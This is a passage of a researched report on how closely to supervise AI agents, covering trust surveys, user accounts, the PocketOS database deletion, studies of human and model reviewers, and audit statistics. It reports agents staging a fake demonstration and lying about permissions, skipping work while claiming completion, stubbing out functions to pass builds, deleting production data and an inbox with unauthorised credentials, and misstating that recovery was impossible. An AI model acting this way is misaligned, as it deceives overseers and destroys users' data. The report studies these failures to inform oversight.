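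Participants expected the most serious types of failure to be the hardest to notice (a correlation of −0.61). These included bypassing a security control and taking a consequential step without asking. Only 5 of 17 participants had experienced an agent bypassing a security control, but some of the other 12 may not have noticed.

People who had experienced a type of failure rated it as less serious than those who had only imagined it, and they were more willing to keep delegating. Mittal and colleagues suggest that experience teaches people practical remedies. Alternatively, people badly hurt by a failure may have stopped using agents and so not qualified for a survey of frequent users. The result also fits Willison's worry that people get used to taking risks.

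### Surveys of trust

Larger surveys ask developers how much they trust AI. The best known comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Its 2025 survey analyzed 49,009 responses from 166 countries, according to ADTmag (2026). The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports that 33% of developers trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code, down from 43% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share who used or planned to use AI tools rose from 76% to 84%.

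These figures don't show that the models got worse. The newer users may have been more skeptical than the early enthusiasts, or people may have started using AI for harder work and run into more errors. The figures also date from June 2025, before the release of GPT-5. A developer who doesn't trust the code may still find it worth using if tests catch most of the mistakes.

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) received 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Our World in Data notes that the question about AI use changed that year, from tools "in your development process" to tools or agents "in your role at work", so the answers aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. It also warns that the sample isn't random, because frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey. Developers who now take all their questions to a model have little reason to visit Stack Overflow,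 so the survey may be missing some of the people who trust AI most.

*Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* (Daws, 2026) reports that developers rank agents among their top tools for writing and testing code but still use manual checks to decide what reaches users.

### Three accounts by heavy users

Detailed accounts by individuals can show how someone decided how closely to supervise a model. Three such accounts from 2026 seem at first to describe quite different technologies.

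Luu writes that an agent will sometimes do something for which you would fire a person on the spot, and that his reaction is to run a thousand more agents. In mid-2025 he asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, it named a plausible change and reported that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video of the bug in the real software. The agent falsely claimed that it lacked permission and offered a video from a simpler test setup. The video convincingly showed the feature working before the change and broken after it. When Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he found that the agent had staged the demonstration in an artificial environment.

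He went on to use agents more and more, relying on large numbers of randomly generated tests to catch their mistakes. This takes a lot of work; he estimates that testing took about 55% of all effort at Centaur, the chip company whose methods he recommends. He also finds that current models design such tests poorly, missing basic cases unless a person directs them or problems in live use reveal the gaps. At his present job, a human still reviews the bug fixes his agents produce from customers' support requests, so the absence of known false alarms there is not evidence about unreviewed work.

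Ryan Greenblatt is much less happy with his agents. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he reports that models oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 a small research project that included reproducing a published experiment, and it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this in its report. Yet when he asked such a model directly whether it had completed all the instructions, which is about the easiest check there is if someone thinks of it, the model typically admitted at once that it hadn't.

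Greenblatt mostly saw the problem on large or difficult tasks whose results a program can't easily check, and he says he pushes models closer to their limits than most people do. His experience is mainly with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and 4.6 was better. He gave a 70% chance that within a year the behavior would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models.

The most successful of the three projects was also by far the largest. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner had Claude translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, and he estimates that a small team would have needed a year to translate it. Claude did it in 11 days with one engineer in charge. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in the project looking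 successful. But in July, Willison found the new version of Bun already running in his own copy of Claude Code.

Sumner's project involved a great deal of supervision, most of it automatic. For each instance of Claude that wrote code, at least two others reviewed the changes and were told to look for reasons the code was wrong. The old program's test suite, which makes about a million checks, also applied to the new one. Sumner also spent most of the 11 days watching the process and reading its output. Early on, the agents interfered with one another's unfinished work, and he had to forbid certain commands. Later, when trying to get the code to compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders. He added a rule for the reviewers, and the agents stopped doing this within hours.

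| | Luu | Greenblatt | Sumner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Finding and fixing bugs | Long, loosely specified research projects | Translating an existing program |
| Model | GPT-5 or 5.1 for the staged video, newer ones since | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | A pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 |
| Automatic tests | Random tests that need his direction | Few that fit the work | About a million existing checks |
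| Cost of a missed error | A bug that users may report | A false result on which later work builds | A crash in a tool with 22 million downloads a month |

All three men saw agents produce something that looked finished but wasn't. The staged video, the skipped experiment and the empty function are much the same failure, but some were noticed sooner than others. An empty function fails a test as soon as the test calls it, but a skipped experiment can go unnoticed until somebody rereads the instructions. Meiklejohn checked for such failures by hand when he clicked through his app, while Sumner's test suite checked for them automatically.

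We can't tell from the accounts how much of the difference came from the tests and how much from the model. Sumner had both the best tests and the newest model, and nobody has published an account of Fable 5 working on Greenblatt's projects.

None of the three was doing simple tasks, meaning work that takes minutes. Sumner's translation comes closest, because it was made up of a huge number of small, mechanical pieces, each with a known correct behavior. It supports leaving such pieces to agents where good tests already exist. Greenblatt's account is weak evidence against leaving simple tasks unchecked, because he says the problems occur mostly on harder ones.

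### How PocketOS lost its database

A simple task can still end in disaster. On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. A production database is the live one that customers depend on. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described what happened:

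1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a login credential that didn't match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. To do so it needed a token, a key that lets software give commands to Railway. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses.
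4. It sent a single command with the token. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, and the volume held the production database.

The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups on the volume. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental counters to pick up cars, but their reservations no longer existed. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

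The agent treated deletion as a reasonable fix for a login problem, took a key meant for something else, and didn't check what it was about to delete. Crane had given it explicit safety rules, and he was paying for what he considered the best model available. He puts a lot of weight on the agent's written "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken and admitted guessing that the deletion would affect only the staging copy. I would give it less weight, because the model wrote it afterward in answer to an accusing question, and it may not describe what led to the deletion. The commands the agent ran are better evidence, and they are enough to show that it acted badly.

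But the agent could do this much harm only because of the access it had. Railway's Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token had the broadest permissions the company offers. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion by direct command took effect immediately.

Crane and Railway disagree about who was responsible for the token. Crane complained that every Railway token could in effect do anything. Abdelwahab answered that narrower ones existed, but conceded that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. The Daily WTF notes that even the narrowest had full control within one environment, so a token for changing production web addresses could also delete production data. It adds that nobody should leave such a token where a junior developer or an agent can find it. A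 narrower token might therefore not have saved PocketOS's data, but the 48-hour delay would have.

The missing delay was a known hazard. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, another customer asked for help after losing a volume on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS accident. An employee replied that deletion by this command was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. After the PocketOS accident, Railway announced the same 48-hour delay for deletions by command in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), dated May 1.

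The agent's judgment mainly affected how likely a violation was, and its access determined most of the severity. With the delay in place, the same bad decision would have caused an outage, but someone could have undone the action. A more careful model with the old access would have made the accident less likely, but the next mistake could have been just as damaging.

Closer attention from Crane would probably not have prevented the deletion. He told Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, that he was watching from his computer as it happened. The deletion took nine seconds, which is too short for a person to notice, understand and stop a command. Preventing it would have required a rule that a person approve deletions beforehand, or a system that refused the command.

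Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. The losses to PocketOS and its customers were real, but much smaller than they looked when Crane wrote his post.

A similar accident had happened at Replit, a company that lets people build software by instructing an agent. In July 2025 its agent deleted data from the production database of a user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told him that restoring the data wouldn't work, but he recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development and production databases, improve its tools for restoring data, and add a mode in which the agent can only plan.

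Both companies responded mainly by limiting what an agent could destroy, rather than waiting for a model that never makes this mistake. Users may not think to do the same. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, people who had experienced a failure were more likely to suggest better instructions or more manual checking, while those who had only imagined one were more likely to suggest restricting permissions. Instructions did not prevent the accident at PocketOS, which already had some against destructive commands.

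### The missing denominator

One well-documented accident is enough to refute the claim that something can't happen. When Crane reported the deletion, Railway's chief executive replied, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." Accidents also give some idea of how bad a failure can be, which is hard to learn from everyday errors or from benchmarks, where the data are fake and a reset restores everything.

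We can't calculate how often agents fail because nobody has counted the tasks they attempted. The Reddit posts could therefore be used to support checking everything an agent does or checking nothing, depending on what we assume. They come from 82,951 users. If each user gave an agent ten tasks a week for the 18 months of the study, agents attempted about 65 million tasks. If the 6,623 reported failures were the only ones, agents failed about once in 10,000 tasks. If users reported only one failure in a thousand, agents failed about once in ten tasks.

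The share of posts that describe a failure, 2.7%, does not show how often agents fail, because it is a share of posts rather than tasks, and people post for many reasons. Trends are equally hard to interpret. Complaints about agents that ignore instructions or depart from plans fell from 31% to 21% of reported failures over the 18 months. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models got better at following instructions. But the share could also have fallen because people complained more about other things, and complaints about wasted time and resources did increase.

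Official accident registers have the same gap. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, describes the harm but doesn't show how many Cursor agents finished their work that Friday without deleting anything. It also records "significant data loss", so a reader who doesn't see later reports would overestimate the damage.

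Occasionally an account mentions the runs where nothing went wrong. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had an agent that ignored her instruction to ask for confirmation and deleted her inbox. In a post that Fortune (2026) quotes, she explained that the agent had worked properly on a test inbox for weeks. In the real inbox, it lost track of her original instruction, which had not happened in the test. Knowing about the weeks of testing is more informative than knowing about the accident alone, but it doesn't give a failure rate for real inboxes.

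A very rough estimate of the failure rate is enough for a few decisions. Suppose losing a database would cost $200,000, and having a person review each deletion costs $1 and stops 70% of the mistaken ones. By the rule for when review pays, the reviews are worthwhile if more than about one deletion in 140,000 would be a mistake. Few owners could be confident that their agent makes fewer mistakes than that, and agents seldom need to delete a database, so the interruptions would be rare. If a mistake costs only a few dollars, as with a mislabeled photo, whether to check depends on the failure rate, which can't be calculated from accident reports.

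## Whether checking catches the errors

The case for having a person review each deletion was based on the assumption that the reviewer would stop 70% of the mistakes. In recent experiments, people reviewing AI output often caught far fewer, which raises the cost of each error caught. If an agent errs on 2% of refund cases and an employee who catches 70% of the errors reviews each case for $1, the review saves money only when an error costs more than $71. If the employee catches 39%, that threshold rises to about $130.

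### Why rare errors are easy to miss

An employee who checks an agent with a 2% error rate reads 49 correct cases for every wrong one, and 499 if the error rate is 0.2%. People who search for something rare tend to decide too readily that it isn't there, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues found it even in newly trained airport screeners.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people who label data missed more targets as the targets became rarer. In one experiment, they missed over half when 10% of the items were targets. Combining several people's judgments didn't help in that experiment, because the typical labeler missed more targets than they found.

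A reviewer can also have a good reason to check less when errors are rare. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a sensible reviewer would spend on each draft from a model. Suppose each minute of checking has the same chance of finding an error that is still there. The reviewer should stop once the remaining chance of an error no longer justifies another minute, which happens at

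remaining error rate = average time to find an error / (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing it)

with all costs in minutes. If an error takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, and a missed one costs 600, the reviewer should stop at 0.85%. That means about 11.5 minutes of checking per draft for a model that errs in 8.5% of drafts, and 3.5 minutes for one that errs in 1.7%. Either way, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A better model saves time but doesn't make the finished work cleaner until its own error rate falls below 0.85%, when checking stops being worthwhile.

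This only works if the reviewer knows the model's error rate. Someone who believes that the first model errs a tenth as often as it really does will not check at all. They will finish each draft about 12 minutes sooner, but the missed errors will leave them or their colleagues 34 minutes worse off overall. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer checking figures in business briefs. When he understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

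### How many errors people find

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills each used a coding agent to write six short functions. Two of the six contained a planted error that the automatic checks missed, two contained an error that made the checks fail, and two were correct. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

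The participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were hardly more confident when they had fixed the error, so a manager couldn't use their confidence to decide which work needed a second look. The time they spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

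Participants' vigilance seemed to fade quickly. They fixed a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a task with failed checks, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true drop could be much smaller.

Two thirds of the tasks in this experiment contained an error, a far higher share than a reviewer would see in most routine work, and rarer errors might be easier to miss. But developers at work might catch more errors because they know their own software and have more reason to care. Participants also improved from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their first three solutions, so feedback or practice may help.

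Reviewers also raise false alarms. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts reviewing an AI's ratings of teaching videos flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, someone checking an agent that is wrong 2% of the time would raise about 11 false alarms for each error caught.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, but the evidence on natural errors isn't reassuring. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI-written medical notes, cites a vendor's preprint in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was right each time, the clinicians missed about three quarters of the faulty notes, but some of the errors it reported may have been false alarms.

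In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a team of AI agents on three real experiments and detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialist agents' errors. These figures understate the person's ability, because agents caught many of the errors themselves. The agents mostly found problems in code and logs, while the person noticed that the measurements had drifted toward the wrong structure in the sample. That observation led the agents to discover a bias in how they chose what to measure.

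### Trust, time pressure and expertise

People may leave an obvious error uncorrected because they think an AI made it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers a student's work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. According to Silicon Canals, 1,339 teachers in Greece took part, and one version showed a score of five on work worth eight points. The screen showed everything the teachers needed to see the mistake. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that teachers were significantly less likely to correct a harsh score if they believed it came from an AI.

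A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions with AI advice. Adding explanations raised their accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. Explanations improve average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 52% of the time. But they also make its remaining errors harder to catch, which outweighs the gain in accuracy if those few errors are harmful enough.

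Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found a similar pattern in experiments with 1,372 people solving reasoning problems. In the first experiment, access to an AI raised accuracy by 25 points when its answers were right and lowered it by 15 points when they were wrong. Wrong AI answers still lowered accuracy in later experiments that added time pressure, or feedback and payment for correct answers.

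Time pressure may do more harm by changing what people check than by changing how they judge it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts abandoned a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. Time pressure didn't change that rate, although it made the resulting estimates less accurate. But *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) found that programmers at hackathons, where teams build software in a limited time, stopped their usual practice of reviewing AI work in small pieces and accepted larger contributions that they checked less carefully.

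Expertise helps, but not enough to make review dependable. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only seven in the advanced group. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US military academy, switched to an AI's wrong identification in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the general public. That experiment tested whether people resist bad advice, which is easier than noticing a hidden error.

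Reviewers can also make good work worse. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that predictions from an older kind of AI didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. They concluded that assigning each case to either the AI or a radiologist would usually be better than combining the two. *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck* (Fuqua, 2026) describes a Yale trial with more than 500 professionals, who often edited a strong model's work back toward average quality.

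### Models as reviewers

Using a second model as the checker avoids the problem of human boredom, but the model may miss errors if it isn't told what to look for. Barres and colleagues had five frontier models read 446 of the simulated workdays in CoworkerBench, three times each, and asked them only whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five flagged only 22% to 38% of the days on which the agent had failed the benchmark's requirements.

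Little of the gap arose because the question was less strict than the benchmark, although an agent can do well overall and still make a mistake. When a model approved a day despite a failed requirement, it had named the problem and approved the day anyway in only 14% of cases. In 47% it never mentioned the problem, and in 39% it described what the agent had done and considered it right. GPT-6.2 Astra offered airtime without permission on two days, and all 30 readings of those days ended in approval. Claude Fable 5.2 noticed the offer but reasoned that "the slot is hers to schedule".

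DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which graded the benchmark using the written requirements, did much better, giving the same verdict as two human reviewers on 94.7% of 150 runs. A company that wants models to check its agents may therefore gain more from writing down who can promise what than from buying a stronger model.

Model reviewers also vary a lot in how many errors they find. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. Greenblatt's agents made the same kind of error when they skipped an experiment and didn't mention it in their report. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would also add up when several systems review the same paper.

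In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the two best systems found between 61% and 81% of planted errors, and two openly available models designed for reviewing found less than 3%. These rates may overstate performance in real use, since every review system tested in *Beyond Imitation* (2026) did worse on real errors than on planted ones.

### Tests and fixed rules

If someone can state exactly what makes a result correct, an ordinary program can check results quickly and with little compute. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) compared such a program with two model reviewers on research claims and their recorded evidence. The program found all 553 planted faults, while the models found 62% and 58%. None of the three raised a false alarm on 19 correct cases, and the program was about ten times faster.

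*Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) reports a similar contrast for medical manuscripts. Fixed rules found all 27 planted defects, while a model given a general review prompt found 11. The rules' perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the researchers planted the kinds of defects the rules were built to detect.

A fixed test works as well on the ten-thousandth case as on the first, so it is well suited to catching rare errors. But the hidden errors in *Looks Fine to Me* had all passed the automatic checks, and most participants then handed the code over.

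### What review costs

OpenAI announced that models could do the tasks in GDPval, its test of professional work, roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo points out that once an expert reviews each result and redoes the bad ones, GPT-5 makes the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster. Even if every result were perfect, review time would limit the speedup to 3.6 times.

In METR's first trial of how AI affects software developers' working time, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Lijo reanalyzed the data and found that AI could have saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. The range is wide because nobody did the same task both with and without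 AI.

That trial used tools from the first half of 2025. In a February update, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the real savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save substantial time, compared with 6% overall.

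The trials timed whole tasks, including time spent instructing the AI and waiting for it, so these results don't show how long review alone takes. But they suggest that by late 2025, AI was probably saving experienced developers time, even counting the time they spent checking its work.

How much human review a system needs also depends on how well its doubtful cases stand out. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites the READY test, in which two systems differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy when working alone. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Better tools can also help reviewers. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an assistant that pointed to the relevant passages in court files cut review time by 24% to 34% and made reviewers more accurate.

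### More code, but few extra releases

Review could also limit how much AI-written code becomes finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated output of developers using all three generations of tools (autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents) as a multiple of output without them.

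| Measure | Output with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, thus rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with effort such as review, coordination and design. If that effort stays fixed while the previous stage's output grows without limit, the stage's own output can grow at most by the factor

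largest possible gain = (1 − θ)^(σ / (σ − 1))

θ is the percentage rise in the stage's output when the previous stage's output rises by 1%, and σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. They estimate σ at 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. If θ were 0.5, even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%.

The estimate of σ doesn't separate review from other human work. It also comes from the shrinking gains, so it can't independently confirm that human effort is what limits releases.

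The table suggests that review explains only part of the pattern. The steepest drop is from lines of code to files, before code is submitted for review, and may occur because agents write longer code. Pull requests also grew much more than projects did, but developers may be submitting more changes to each project. Each release may also contain more improvements than it used to, and some projects may never have been meant for release.

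Review could still slow the last steps. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites a vendor's data on 22,000 developers showing that review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than output. Demand may be another limit, since Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in online stores but no increase in total use.

### What to do if review is weak

One response to weak human review is to rely less on it and more on automatic checks and narrower permissions. In Lijo's model, cutting the average time to find an error from five minutes to 30 seconds lowers the share of drafts that go out with an error from 0.85% to about 0.085%. Limits on what an agent can do, such as Railway's delay on deletions, help even when nobody notices the mistake in time.

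*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) tested several safeguards on six agents. With restricted permissions alone, 19.4% of runs contained a high-severity error. Adding fixed rules lowered this to 16.7%, and adding a model as a checker lowered it to 13.2%. The extra checks reduced the share of runs with these errors by about a third, but the remaining rate is still too high for a hospital to accept without further review.

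Such results can also support the opposite conclusion, that people shouldn't delegate the work at all. Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap* argues that companies can't delegate even moderately complex work to AI without costly oversight, and cites the GitHub study as evidence of modest returns. The argument is strong for work like the radiology tasks, where errors are serious and the available checks miss most of them. It is weaker for simple tasks, because most of its evidence comes from harder work and from models such as GPT-5.5, which newer models clearly outperform.

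Keeping the work with people doesn't remove errors either. Without AI, people got about 9% of the questions in Humanity's First Exam wrong. Lijo therefore compares the whole process with and without AI, including any review, and counts the errors left at the end. If the AI process is faster but leaves more errors, it is worth using when

cost of an error < time saved per task / extra errors per task

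Suppose that, after any checking, the refund shop's agent saves two minutes per case and leaves one more error per hundred cases than an employee would. Delegating then saves time overall if the extra error takes less than 200 minutes to correct. If the agent leaves fewer errors than the employee, the shop has no reason, on grounds of time or errors, to keep the work with people, even if its reviewers miss most of the agent's errors.

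## Studies that could decide the question

Whether the refund shop should prefer the agent or the employee depends on how often each makes mistakes, how much those mistakes cost, and how many of them a check would stop. Nobody has measured all of this for a representative sample of routine work, but the studies that would do so are fairly easy to describe, and some would be cheap to run.

### What each position predicts

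People who argue about supervision rarely put numbers on their views. The table gives the predictions that their arguments imply.

| Question | Little checking is needed | Every output needs checking | Checking should depend on the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often do agents fail at routine tasks? | So rarely that most reviews cost more than they save | Often enough for most reviews to pay, and in forms that no rule foresaw | Rates and losses differ widely between types of task |
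| What does human review add to automatic tests? | Few extra errors caught | Many | Many on a few costly types of task, few elsewhere |
| Do people make fewer costly errors at the same work? | No | Yes | On some types of task |
| Does an agent's confidence show which runs failed? | Yes, or failures are too rare to matter | No, it sounds just as sure when it is wrong | Well enough to use where errors are cheap |

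Researchers have to replace words like "often" with numbers before the study starts, or each side will claim that the result supports its view. They can base those numbers on the failure rate above which review is worth its cost. If a review costs $1 and catches 70% of errors, and an error costs $100, that rate is about 1.4%. If an error costs $1,000, it is about 0.14%.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) defends a stronger version of the second position. It argues that neither testing before release nor reading finished output can reliably catch agents' errors, so people have to assess an agent's actions as it works. If that is right, stopping an agent midway should prevent clearly more losses than reading its results.

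### A random audit of real tasks

Benchmark designers choose their tasks, usage logs miss errors that nobody noticed, and accident reports have no denominator. A random audit would avoid all three problems:

1. Several companies list every request to an agent that a competent worker could finish in minutes. They list it when someone makes it, so requests that the agent refuses or abandons still count.
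2. A computer draws a random sample from the list.
3. Someone who knows the job works out the correct result without seeing the agent's report. The auditor then compares the company's records before and after the run, to catch unwanted changes as well as missing ones.
4. The auditor notes what each failure cost, or would have cost, and whether anyone had already noticed it.
5. The researchers publish both failures and attempts for each type of task.

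The shop can run this audit while employees still approve every refund, because an auditor can score the refund that the agent proposed before an employee corrected it. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar method. They tested the cars with a trained driver ready to take over, and worked out afterward whether the car would have crashed if the driver had not intervened.

Two studies from 2026 come fairly close to deciding the question. One of them, *CARE*, examines a customer-service agent in live use and reports confirmed failures as a share of all cases. But it counts only failures that reviewers confirmed and describes the result as a lower bound on the defect rate, while an owner who wants to stop checking needs an upper bound.

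The other study bears on Meiklejohn's complaint that his agent's failures kept taking new forms. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next run will fail in a way nobody has seen yet. The classic estimate, which statisticians also use for undiscovered animal species, is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once divided by the number of runs. If 20 kinds of failure each occurred exactly once in 1,000 refund cases, the chance that the next case brings a new kind is about 2%.

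A developer who recalculates the chance of a new kind of failure after every run and stops at the first reassuring figure will tend to stop too early. Li and colleagues devised an upper bound on that chance that stays valid whenever the developer stops, and tested it on about 5,000 real coding sessions with 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show with 95% confidence that the chance was below 10%. That is a lot of testing for a modest assurance, which gives some support to Meiklejohn. But the sessions were programming work of all sizes, a model labeled what counted as a failure, and the study doesn't measure how much harm the failures did.

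### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the auditor checks n independent tasks and finds no failures. The number of clean runs needed to show, with confidence C, that the failure rate is below f is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − f)

If a model completes n runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below f therefore takes about 3/f runs with no failures.

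Safety engineers already sort systems by failure rate. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four "safety integrity levels". For a protective device that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutoff, each level allows a tenth as many dangerous failures as the level below it.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Safety integrity level with this limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1 |
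| 1% | 299 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 4 |

(Rabanser and colleagues give one in 100,000 for the top level, which is the lower edge of its band.)

At $1 each, 3,000 checks cost $3,000, which may be too much for a small shop but is trivial for a company that sells agents. The result would be worth having because, at a failure rate below 0.1%, a $1 review that catches 70% of errors saves money only if an error costs more than about $1,400.

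A good agent can easily fail this test, though. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure. The audit should therefore include more tasks and allow some failures. With one failure, it takes about 4,700 tasks to show a rate below 0.1%, and with two failures, about 6,300. The shop must not start again after each failure until it gets a clean streak, since even a mediocre agent will produce one eventually.

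Measuring a failure rate takes more tasks than showing that it is low. To estimate the rate to within a fifth of its value, an auditor has to see about 96 failures, which takes about 9,600 tasks at a failure rate of 1% and 96,000 at 0.1%. The number of tasks needed therefore grows as agents become more reliable.

Disasters are too rare for these studies to measure. In the earlier example of database deletions, the break-even point was one mistake in 140,000, and showing that an agent is below it would take 420,000 deletions without a mistake. Aviation has the same problem on a larger scale. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which no test program could demonstrate. Engineers reach such figures by combining independent safeguards and analyzing how each can fail. Two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 times will both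 fail once in a million, if their failures are independent. A 48-hour delay on deletions is a much better second safeguard than a second model, which often makes the same mistakes as the first.

### Why repeated runs of a few tasks count for less

If an agent always fails at some tasks and always succeeds at the rest, repeating a task adds no information. An audit that reaches 3,000 runs by giving the agent 100 tasks 30 times each then has only 100 observations, and its upper bound is about 3%, not 0.1%.

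Most agents are somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same task, and each task gets m runs, then

effective number of runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Khurdi found a correlation of 0.21 between repeated runs of the same task for harmful changes to a database, and cites a correlation of 0.48 for scores on another test, ClawsBench. At these values, 3,000 runs on 100 tasks give about as much information as 420 and 200 independent runs, respectively. The correlation for ordinary refunds could be quite different, so an auditor who wants a general failure rate should run 3,000 different tasks once each.

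Repeated runs address a separate question, whether a particular task is safe to delegate. Claude Opus 4.6 did damage in 5 of 32 runs of Khurdi's approval task. At that rate, a single trial run would show no damage 84% of the time, and it would take about 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) reports that even without random word choice, identical reruns changed whether the answer was right on 8% of one model's questions.

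### Supervising some tasks at random

An audit can show how often an agent fails, but not what supervision is worth. If a company compares the tasks it reviews with those it doesn't, the reviewed ones will probably look worse, because people choose to review the risky ones. Random assignment removes this bias:

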